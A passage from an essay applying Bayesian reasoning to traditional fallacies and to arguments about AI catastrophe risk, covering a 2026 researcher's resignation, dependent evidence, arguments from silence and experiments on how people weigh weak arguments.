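Kevin Korb disagrees with textbooks that present many of these moves as simple mistakes. His *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (2004) applies Bayesian reasoning to a variety of traditional fallacies and finds more merit in them than people generally acknowledge. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares two arguments with the same structure. Arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is silly, but arguing that a drug is safe because fifty studies reported in the *Lancet* found no side effects is much more reasonable. The studies would probably have found serious side effects if there were any, whereas people would fail to disprove ghosts whether or not ghosts exist. By the same reasoning, the strength of the argument "nobody has shown that this AI system is dangerous" depends on how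 likely the tests already run were to reveal a danger.

Hahn and colleagues also treat a source's reliability as part of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are worn. She assumes he says this to 90% of drivers with worn brakes and 10% of drivers with good ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Then she learns that he earns a commission on new brakes and tells 60% of drivers with good brakes that theirs are worn, so the ratio drops to 1.5. His word is now only weak evidence that her brakes are worn, but the commission gives her no reason to think they are good. If he takes off the wheel and shows her a brake pad worn down to bare metal, the commission hardly matters, because she can see the problem herself.

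When we accept testimony, such as the mechanic's word, we believe something because a particular person says it. An argument gives reasons we can examine, whoever offers them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone rejects Thompson's proposal for the wetlands because police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. According to the entry, her plan may still be very good. But if the plan relies on a count of rare birds that only she made, it matters whether she has invented counts before.

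Most real arguments contain some testimony. Hahn and colleagues note that people should judge an argument for a medical treatment differently if it comes from a doctor rather than an anonymous blog. Few patients can check the premises themselves. In much of the debate about AI, outsiders can't check them either, because they can't inspect the most important systems or attend the meetings where companies decide what to do with them.

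Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that attacks on a person form a distinct kind of fallacy. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, warns that unconscious biases can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who know it is irrelevant.

Schaden also asks what speakers gain from guilt by association, which means pointing out that some notorious villain shared an opponent's opinion. If the opponent is listening, the speaker wants to shame them into dropping the opinion. If the speaker is addressing other people, the speaker wants them to stop considering what the opponent says. This works best when few listeners hold the opinion, because those who do may think, "I believe that too, and I'm no villain," decide that the speaker has no better argument, and turn against the speaker.

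Schaden adds that the opinion must be linked somehow to what made the villain a villain, since even the worst people agree with everyone else about which side of the road to drive on. He thinks guilt by association is better at rallying supporters than at changing opponents' minds. It can therefore be rational for a speaker to use it even though it gives no one a good reason to believe the speaker.

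### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social network X. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the announcement had over 115 million views by the following day.

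Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. This is testimony about what those people think, and readers, who were not in those conversations, have to decide whether to believe him. His fears and those of the people he worked with are also some evidence about whether AI really could kill everyone, but an argument would be much better evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but doubts that they have much expertise in how the world works outside their technical field.

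Marcus also reports several attacks on Coxon. People spread falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and someone called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Both claims would be relevant to his testimony if true, because a junior employee who had just arrived would know little about what executives say in private. The first has some truth behind it, since Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. That makes him a better witness about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

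Another attack, in a social media thread, portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative. Marcus found no real evidence for this. Even if it were true, it would only be a reason to look harder at Coxon's motives and would have no bearing on what an AI system can do.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes a more serious case. He writes that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Goertzel puts the amount at $20,159 but admits that the exact figure is online gossip. Many effective altruists were worried about AI long before then. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was already worried when he took the jobs, and that the press wrongly presented him as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

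If Goertzel is right, Coxon's giving up such a job doesn't show that he saw something terrible there, as readers might have thought. An ordinary engineer might not have left without such a reason, but someone who arrived worried might have left worried whatever he saw. Still, Coxon's earlier beliefs are a poor reason to think he made up what he says his colleagues told him.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. In the reply, which Marcus reproduces, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's job is to study how AI systems could go wrong, so he may be more worried than most of his colleagues, but his reply still makes it very hard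 to claim that Coxon invented the fear.

Goertzel also brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023. He says it would be unfair to judge the whole movement by Bankman-Fried's conduct, but then adds that the connection is no coincidence. The fraud has no bearing on Coxon's case, because it doesn't make AI safer or make it more likely that Coxon misheard his colleagues.

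Another suspicion is that people talk about extinction to make AI companies look powerful and raise their value. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested and had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer to the suspicion about money, but it doesn't rule out other motives, and Goertzel cites an interview in which Coxon said he hoped to keep communicating with the public about AI.

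Later in September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with outside organisations. If the sources are right, Coxon said something untrue about his own campaign, and listeners should trust his unsupported word somewhat less, but they would have no reason to trust Hubinger's less.

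Marcus notes that Coxon has not spelled out an argument for extinction, presumes that Coxon's argument resembles the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and criticises the book instead. He calls the book the best attempt he has seen, so he isn't attacking the weakest opponent. But until Coxon says what his argument is, refuting the book does little to show whether he has a good one.

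### The comparison with Scientology

In the same post, Marcus writes that the *New York Times Book Review* dismissed the book as like Scientology. In an earlier post, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he contrasts this comparison with the physicist Max Tegmark's view that it was the most important book of the decade, and says the truth is somewhere in between. A reader could easily think the newspaper had judged the book's claims as baseless as Scientology's.

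The reviewer was Stephen Marche, as the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* confirms. Book Marks' page of the same name, which excerpts reviews, has the original wording. Marche wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual" and complained about its strange parables and the extra notes that readers have to open with QR codes. He also compared following its tangents to being stuck in a room with annoying students on mushrooms. These complaints about the writing may be good reasons not to buy the book, but they have no bearing on whether superhuman AI would kill people.

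It is an association fallacy to reject the book's conclusion because the book resembles a Scientology manual and Scientology's teachings are false. A more specific resemblance could matter. For example, if a group punished members for doubting its leaders, outsiders would have good reason to treat the members' agreement as weaker evidence, but they would still need to answer any argument the group published.

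Another review on the same page criticises the argument, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on flat assertions and shaky analogies instead of evidence. If that is accurate, it undercuts the book, however well it is written. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also wishes the book had had a better editor and had defended some of its assumptions properly, but accepts one of its main claims, that a superintelligent system with long-term plans and no particular wish for humans to live happily would be the end of us.

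## How doubt spreads between related arguments in probability theory

When a critic refutes an argument for AI catastrophe, listeners have to decide how worried to be without it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that helps. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that a particular argument about it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its reasoning works. Then:

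P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | not A) is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound. We can call it the listener's fallback, because it is their credence in a catastrophe after a critic has refuted the argument.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.3 chance that an argument for an AI takeover is sound. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.8 if it is sound and 0.1 if it isn't, which gives 0.31 overall. If a critic then convinces her that the argument is unsound, her credence in catastrophe falls to 0.1. Her brother agrees with her about the argument, but he puts the probability of catastrophe at only 0.01 if it is unsound, so his credence falls from about 0.25 to 0.01. Her credence is now ten times his. Discussing the argument further won't resolve this difference, because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in some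 other way. Someone whose credence drops to zero after the refutation has assumed that AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any other way.

Ord and colleagues mainly apply the formula to arguments for safety. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

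The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of AI catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the estimate would be 20%. The overall estimate is then about 91%.

In one case, a safety argument turned out to be flawed but the danger still looked tiny. Physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. They argued that similar collisions happen naturally throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars are still there. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone considering the question would live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is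 weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

A fallback, the probability that an argument's conclusion is true if the argument is unsound, is an average over all the ways the argument could be unsound. An argument for an AI takeover could fail because AI stops improving, which would make a takeover much less likely, or because its author got a detail about computer chips wrong, which would barely change the risk. Once listeners know what went wrong, they can replace the average with an estimate based on that specific flaw.

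### Two scenarios that share a premise

Suppose someone describes two catastrophes. In one, a general stages a coup with an army of robots. In the other, companies run by machines buy up the farmland and people starve. Both require robots that can do almost any physical work, and a listener has a credence of 0.5 that such robots will exist. The coup also requires one person to gain command of the robots, and the famine requires governments to allow the land purchases. The listener gives each of these unshared premises a credence of 0.4. Assume the three premises are independent, so learning whether one is true wouldn't change the listener's credence in the others.

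Each scenario has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability that at least one of them happens is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. This is less than the sum of their probabilities, 0.4, because both could happen.

| What the listener learns | Capable robots | Famine | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| There will be no capable robots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
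| Nobody can gain command of the robots | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| There will be no coup, for an unknown reason | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Refuting the shared premise rules out both scenarios. The total is zero only because the example includes no scenario that could happen without robots, such as an engineered pathogen.

If a critic shows instead that nobody could gain command of the robots, the total falls from 0.32 to 0.20, but only because the coup no longer contributes to it. The famine is as likely as before, so doubt has not spread to it.

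In the last row, a reliable forecaster says that there will be no coup but doesn't explain why. It might be that nobody gains command, or that the robots never work. A robot coup is impossible without capable robots, and even with them there is a 0.6 chance that no coup happens. The forecast is therefore slight evidence against capable robots, and the listener's credence in them falls to 0.375. The famine also requires capable robots, so its probability falls to 0.15. Someone who hears only that a scenario is wrong therefore has a legitimate reason to become a little more sceptical of similar ones.

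If the forecaster then explains that nobody will gain command, this extra scepticism should disappear. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes the same pattern with a lawn. A wet lawn suggests that the sprinkler was on, but learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely again, because the rain accounts for the water. Statisticians call this explaining away. In the robot example, the general's failure to gain command accounts for the missing coup, so credence in capable robots returns to 0.5 and credence in the famine to 0.2.

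This protection is also called screening off. According to LessWrong's *Screening off*, B screens off C from A if P(A | B and C) = P(A | B). Here A is the famine, B is the fact that nobody can command the robots, and C is the absence of a coup. Once the listener knows B, learning C does not change the probability of A.

This means that a critic who dismisses the coup argument without giving a reason can cast more doubt on the famine argument than one who explains the mistake, provided that listeners trust them both. The explanation keeps doubt from spreading to the famine argument only if the private premises are independent. If both depend on governments being careless, evidence that governments will keep tight control of robots also makes it less likely that they will let people starve.

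The calculation also works in the other direction. If engineers build the robots, the probability of each scenario rises to 0.4 and the probability of at least one catastrophe rises to 0.64. A campaigner who would count that as support for both scenarios has to accept that evidence against the robots being built would weaken both.

### One method behind ten warnings

Arguments can also share a method. Suppose a laboratory uses one test on ten AI systems and warns that each would deceive its users. A reader is 70% confident that the test is sound. If the test is sound, 10% of its warnings are false, compared with 60% if it is unsound. Assume that, once we know whether the test is sound, one false warning doesn't make another more likely.

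The reader picks a warning at random, checks it and finds that it is false. This is six times as likely if the test is unsound, so the reader's credence in the test falls from 0.7 to 0.28:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

The next warning from this test also deserves less trust, because its chance of being false is now 46%, up from 25% before the check.

Now suppose a critic goes through all ten warnings looking for a false one, finds one and publishes it. The reader learns only that at least one of the ten is false. An unsound test would almost certainly produce at least one, but a sound test would do so 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The reader's credence that the test is sound falls only to 0.60, and a new warning has a 30% chance of being false.

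This is a numerical example of a weak man argument. A false warning is weaker evidence when the critic searched for it than when the reader picked the same warning at random. With a hundred warnings to search, the critic could almost certainly have found a false one even if the test was sound, so the reader's credence would have stayed at about 0.70.

The results a critic omits can matter more than the ones reported. If the critic checked all ten warnings and found exactly one false, the reader's credence in the test should rise above 0.99, because an unsound test would hardly ever get nine out of ten right. Readers who see only the false warning become more suspicious of the test, even though the full results strongly support it.

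A critic can avoid this problem by attacking the strongest warning instead. Suppose the laboratory names the warning it is most confident in, and such a warning is false 2% of the time if the test is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. If that warning turns out to be false, credence that the test is sound drops to about 0.09.

It no longer matters how the critic chose the example if the example exposes a fault in the test itself, such as a scoring program that counted the researchers' instructions as the AI system's answers.

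Advocates can also mislead people by how they choose examples. Someone who publicises the most alarming of ten rough estimates will probably pick one that is too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse.

### When nobody has a strong argument

A jury may suspect a lawyer who offers only a weak alibi, and we can use probability theory to work out when such suspicion is justified. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of James, who is applying to study mathematics. His maths teacher writes a reference that says only that he is punctual and polite. These are good qualities, but the reader will suspect that James is bad at maths, since the teacher would surely have mentioned it if he were good.

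Let h be the hypothesis that James is good at maths. The teacher can say that he is, say that he isn't, or say nothing about it. Call the last possibility n. By Bayes' rule:

P(h | n) = P(n | h) × P(h) / P(n)

Silence therefore lowers credence in h when P(n | h) is lower than P(n). But P(n) is a weighted average of P(n | h) and P(n | not h). If P(n | h) is below this average, P(n | not h) must be above it. As long as the reader is not already certain about h, silence counts against it exactly when:

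P(n | h) < P(n | not h)

Silence is evidence against a claim if it would be less likely were the claim true than were it false. A tutor who meets James once a term would probably say nothing about his maths either way, so the tutor's silence is almost no evidence about it. At the other extreme, a railway timetable lists every stop, so if Oxford isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. Most searches fall in between. A man who has looked for a red sock in the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly sure he has lost it, and surer still after searching the whole house. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way.

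The same condition applies to arguments about AI. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.2 that some risk is real. She thinks that someone would have a strong argument for it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't, since people can argue well for false claims. She searches thoroughly and finds no strong argument. Her credence should fall to about 0.07:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.07

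If she had found a strong argument, her credence would have risen to 0.4. She can't treat a strong argument as support and its absence as neutral, because her credences after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 0.2 she started with. The same goes for someone who looks for a good argument that AI is safe and finds only bad ones.

Refuting the best available argument for a risk can leave a listener's credence lower than it was before she heard the argument, which qualifies the claim that undercutting an argument returns her to her earlier credence. Suppose her credence starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 when she hears what everyone considers the best argument for the risk. A critic then refutes it, and nobody has a better one. Her credence should fall to 0.07 rather than return to 0.2, because she held 0.2 before she knew whether a strong argument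 existed.

But most people haven't searched thoroughly. Suppose she has read only one magazine article, and had a one in ten chance of finding a strong argument there if one existed. Then her credence should fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

Sometimes a danger is real but nobody can make a strong argument for it. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The designers' lack of an argument for a much bigger explosion was poor evidence of safety, because they would not have seen the danger with that reaction missing from their model.

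People who worry about AI systems that don't exist yet can fairly say something similar. But the excuse becomes less convincing as more people study the question and as existing systems become more like the feared ones.

### Ten leaky buckets

People often admit that none of their arguments is convincing on its own but claim that together they make a good case. The philosopher Antony Flew objected to this in a 1966 book about the supposed proofs of God's existence. He compared failed proofs to leaky buckets, saying that if one won't hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. Alasdair MacIntyre had already written that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one".

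Richard Swinburne, in the second edition of *The Existence of God* (2004), replies that arguments that fail separately can succeed together. "All students have long hair" and "Smith is a student" together prove that Smith has long hair, though neither statement does alone. In another of his examples, Smith is suspected of murdering Mrs Jones. Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from her death, and was near the scene. None of these facts alone makes it probable that he killed her, but all three together may.

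Suppose the murderer is one of the 10,000 people in a town, and each is equally likely to be guilty before the police find any clues. Suppose also that the blood has a likelihood ratio of 50, the motive 20 and Smith's presence nearby 30. Any one of these clues alone leaves the probability that he did it below 1%. If the clues are independent once we know whether he is guilty, their ratios multiply to 30,000, and the probability rises to about 75%.

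Then a detective learns that Smith is a butcher whose shop is next door to Mrs Jones's house. He would have had blood on his hands and been nearby even if he were innocent, so the ratios for those two clues drop to about 1. Only the motive still counts against him, and the probability that he did it falls to about 0.2%.

Flew is right about arguments that give no support at all. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten of them combined still have a ratio of 1. But ten independent arguments with a ratio of only 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a credence of 0.1 to about 0.86. Showing that each argument on a list of arguments for AI risk is inconclusive therefore does not refute their combined case. A critic would need to show that the arguments give no support, that they all depend on the same thing, or that there is better evidence on the other side.

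Graham Oppy (2006), in *Arguing About Gods*, agrees with Flew that if several attempted proofs all have false premises, combining them produces a longer argument that is still defective, and that if one of them works, the others are unnecessary. He thinks it makes much more sense to accumulate evidence, but then the only interesting question is how likely the claim is given all the relevant evidence. By that standard, a list of twenty reasons to fear AI, or twenty reasons not to, doesn't establish much if it leaves out the reasons on the other side.

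### One strong argument or many weak ones

Users of an online forum have debated whether to rely on one strong argument or many weak ones. A mathematician who defended relying on many weak arguments had long looked for a single strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and kept changing position as new evidence came in. People with better judgment seemed to draw on many weak arguments instead.

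The mathematician's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. Six arguments supported it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that employers take such a degree as a sign of intelligence. Each has an obvious counterargument. For example, the graduates may earn more because they were more able to begin with. But if each counterargument has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is only 1 in 64.

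That doesn't make the claim 98% likely, since a weak argument that survives is still weak. The mathematician also admitted that the counterarguments weren't fully independent and settled on about 90% confidence, which still seems high for six arguments of this kind.

Hidden dependence between arguments is the most serious problem with this approach. Suppose an investor likes a startup because its industry is growing, colleagues recommend it, the product sounds exciting and talented people are joining. A bubble could be causing all four, so they may not be separate reasons to invest. Critics added that weak arguments are easy to invent, and that people surrounded by believers will hear many for one side and few for the other. The mathematician agreed that these were weaknesses and recommended using both approaches.

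One partial remedy is to list four to eight things we would expect to see if the claim were true, and then check for them. Making the list first makes it harder to count only the successes.

### Evidence that stands or falls together

*A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) develops a theory of independent support partly inspired by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Roughly, two pieces of evidence for a claim are independent if learning one doesn't change how strongly the other supports it.

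Pilditch and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a storm. The listener initially puts the chance of a storm at 50%, and Alex's prediction raises it to 68%. Jessie's prediction then raises it to 82% if she and Alex heard different weather forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

The gap widens if Alex's forecast turns out to be a recording of last week's. The listener then returns to 68% if Jessie heard a different forecast, because her prediction still counts, but to 50% if she heard the same one. Sharing a source therefore lowers the listener's confidence by 6 percentage points while people trust the source and by 18 after it fails. Similarly, ten researchers who fear AI because of the same experiment may look nearly as convincing as ten who have separate reasons, until someone finds a mistake in the experiment.

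Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between people who share evidence, people who talk to each other, and people who have similar training. A mix-up at the laboratory could mislead two doctors who read the same blood test. If they ordered separate tests but had the same teacher, they might misread the results in the same way.

Independent evidence isn't always stronger, however. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare ways of getting support for a hypothesis from instruments that may not work. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, sets out a simplified version of their model. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let r be the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive result.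 Two positive results from the same instrument give more support than one each from two instruments when:

(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 0.5

Suppose r and a are both 0.2, so the left side is 0.64, and a scientist's credence in the hypothesis is 0.2. One positive result raises it to 0.36. A second positive result raises it to 0.56 if it comes from a different instrument, but to 0.64 if it comes from the same one. An instrument that gives random results would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is a sign that this one works.

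Claveau objects that faulty instruments usually produce the same error every time. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to detect neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, travelling faster than light. The official explanation was a defect in its detector, and repeating the measurement without fixing the defect would not have helped. If faulty instruments always repeat their errors, a second positive result from the same instrument leaves the scientist's credence at 0.36, while one from a different instrument still raises it to 0.56.

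This restores the idea that varied evidence is better, but only when fully independent instruments are compared with a single shared one. When Claveau allowed for partial independence, greater independence still did not always increase support. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models for assuming that an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information.

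Even when one instrument gives more support, that support is easier to destroy. If the scientist discovers that the single instrument gives random results, credence falls from 0.64 back to 0.20. With two instruments, discrediting one reduces it from 0.56 to 0.36. A laboratory that repeats one test on an AI system may build a stronger case than several laboratories using different tests, but a critic who discredits that test could undermine the whole case.

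Physicists guarded against this when they assessed the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. They wanted to know whether it could produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe their answer as three arguments in sequence:

1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would quickly decay.
2. If it didn't decay, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either. In that case, the black holes that cosmic rays make naturally would be just as dangerous, and the Earth has survived those.
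3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or it would also destroy certain dense stars that astronomers can see are still there.

A critic who refuted the claim about decay would still have two other arguments to answer. Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together are much stronger than any one alone, but they want more work on the chance that all three fail before anyone treats the question as settled.

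People can rarely calculate how much their pieces of evidence depend on each other. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who listens to Alex and Jessie and then reports that there will be a storm. How much to trust Danny depends partly on whether he took into account that Alex and Jessie had heard the same forecast. The usual probability models can't work this out, because they take Danny's reliability as an input. The problem is worse on social media, where nobody knows who has been listening to whom. A reader who sees fifty people repeat a criticism of AI risk usually can't tell how many of them thought of it independently.

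### Ten objections at 20% each

Suppose a critic raises ten objections to an argument for AI risk. A listener gives each a 20% chance of being right, and any one of them, if right, would refute the argument. If the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they all assume that AI systems will never pursue goals of their own, the chance is only 20%. If they form two independent groups of five, and the objections in each group are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 36%.

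If a defender of the argument refutes one of the objections, the chance that at least one of the others is right is still 87% if the objections are independent, but zero if they are either all right or all wrong. A critic can't claim both that the objections are so varied that one of them must be right and that they all express the same deep problem.

The same arithmetic applies when someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 20% chance. They can't claim an 89% chance of catastrophe if all ten need the same breakthrough in robotics.

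Dependence has the opposite effect on an argument that needs all its premises to be true. If an argument for AI risk has ten premises with an 80% chance each, the chance that they are all true is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they are either all true or all false. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of ten premises to argue that AI is safe may therefore be wrongly assuming independence, as may someone who lists ten possible disasters to argue that it is deadly. In both cases it helps to suppose that one item is false and ask whether the others still look as likely.

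## Experiments on how people respond to weak and refuted arguments

Harris and colleagues tested whether people hold a referee's silence against an applicant, as they sometimes should under probability theory. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James, the mathematics applicant in their example, showing his date of birth, address and school grades. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept him, then read a referee's comments and rated him again.

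One group read a reference from the teacher who taught James maths for his final school exams, which said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. A second group read the same remark after a strong argument from the same teacher, that James was clever and able to analyse other people's proofs. A third group read the weak remark from a personal tutor who met James once a term.

The first group's average rating started at 58 and fell after the weak remark. The second group's average was about 78 after the strong argument, and the remark about punctuality raised it further. The tutor's remark had no reliable effect. The theory predicts this pattern, because a teacher who has already praised James's maths has not stayed silent about it. One student explained a lower rating by writing that the referee "left out lots of information about his ability".

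Harris and colleagues also checked whether the students' ratings fitted their own assumptions. They asked the students how likely the referee would be to mention James's ability if he was good at maths and if he wasn't, then used Bayes' rule to predict each student's rating. The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Of the 62 students who read only the weak remark and answered these questions, only four gave answers that predicted no drop. None of them showed a drop, but four people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The answers of the other 58 predicted a drop, yet they included most of the tutor's group, whose average rating didn't reliably change.

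### The Stick Contest

The students had to guess what the teacher knew and wanted. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, removed most of this guesswork with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The judge knows what both contestants want, and neither can lie about a stick's length.

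The researchers analysed the answers of 723 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants first saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge with a new set of hidden sticks. In the version with the weakest evidence, either the contestant who wanted "longer" showed a 6-inch stick or the one who wanted "shorter" showed a 4-inch stick.

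A 6-inch stick favours "longer" only if we ignore how the contestant chose it. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. If the contestant picked the 6-inch stick at random, the probability that the five sticks average more than 5 inches is about 54%. If she always shows her longest stick, the probability drops to about 3%, because none of the other four can be longer than 6 inches.

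Weak evidence counted against the contestant only among participants who had predicted that she would show the strongest evidence first. These participants, about 67% of the total, gave an average judgment of 34.7 when the evidence was weak, on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 33% had expected her to show something weaker, and their average was 50.1.

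An average of 34.7 is still far from 3%, and the researchers' model of the speaker helps explain the gap. In the model, a speaker chooses among true pieces of evidence, and is more likely to choose a piece the more it would persuade someone who took it at face value. One number sets the strength of this preference, from zero, where the speaker chooses at random, to very high values, where the speaker always chooses the most persuasive piece. The listener infers the hidden sticks from the speaker's choice. The value that best fitted the participants' judgments was about 2.3, which describes a speaker who prefers strong evidence but doesn't always show the strongest.

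A simpler explanation, which Harris and colleagues attribute to McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), is that listeners expect an argument to reach a minimum strength and count it against the speaker if it falls short. In the Stick Contest, the speaker model, which used each participant's prediction about the speaker, scored better than this simpler explanation, but the margin was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The split between the two groups is stronger evidence for the speaker model, because the simpler explanation does not predict it.

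However, the researchers did not assign people to the two groups. Those who expected weaker sticks might have been less attentive or less motivated, although they passed attention checks and many gave sensible reasons. Some may have thought a clever contestant would hold back her strongest evidence to seem neutral. Everyone also predicted the contestants' choices before judging, which may have made them think about motives more than usual.

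The game also shows why it matters who selects an argument. If the contestant arguing for "shorter" always shows his shortest stick, and that stick is 6 inches long, then every stick is at least 6 inches long and the average must be above 5. The experiment did not include this case, but a similar one arises when a hostile critic looks for the worst argument for AI risk. A terrible argument chosen this way is a weak man and poor evidence about the rest, but if the worst argument the critic can find is fairly good, the others are probably better.

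### Adding and averaging

Most people who argue for something give more than one reason, and some reasons are usually weaker than others. Suppose a listener scores a strong argument 8 and a weak one 2. Including the weak argument raises her overall score from 8 to 10 if she adds the scores, but lowers it to 5 if she averages them, in which case the speaker would have done better to leave it out.

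*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments on how adding weaker arguments to a strong one affects people's ratings of a proposal. Participants read a short German text supporting a proposal, such as a politician's social media post or a newspaper article. Some saw only a strong argument, and others saw the same argument after three or four weaker ones. All participants then rated the proposal on five-point scales between opposites such as "bad" and "good" or "not useful" and "useful".

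| Proposal | Lesser arguments | Strong argument alone | Strong and lesser arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | Three, close to moderate | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Moving a railway line | Three weak | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | Four weak | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Yearly health checks for young adults | Three weak | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Yearly health checks for young adults | Three moderate | 3.56 | 4.07 |

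The strong argument for the railway was that passengers would save half an hour, and the weak ones were that the ride would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The strong argument for the health check was early detection of heart disease, and the weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a break from one's daily routine.

Weak arguments reduced support for three of the proposals by between a third and a half of a standard deviation. For the swimming pool proposal, the reduction was 0.39 standard deviations, which is noticeable but not large. Moderate arguments increased support.

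Obermaier and Koch had intended the arguments for the cultural centre to be weak too. After the first two experiments gave opposite results, they noticed that readers had rated those arguments near the middle of the scale, and suggested that only clearly weak arguments do harm. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they then tested it. Before the health-check experiment, 55 students rated 21 arguments, and the researchers used the ratings to choose weak and moderate ones. The results matched both predictions.

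### When averaging is a mistake

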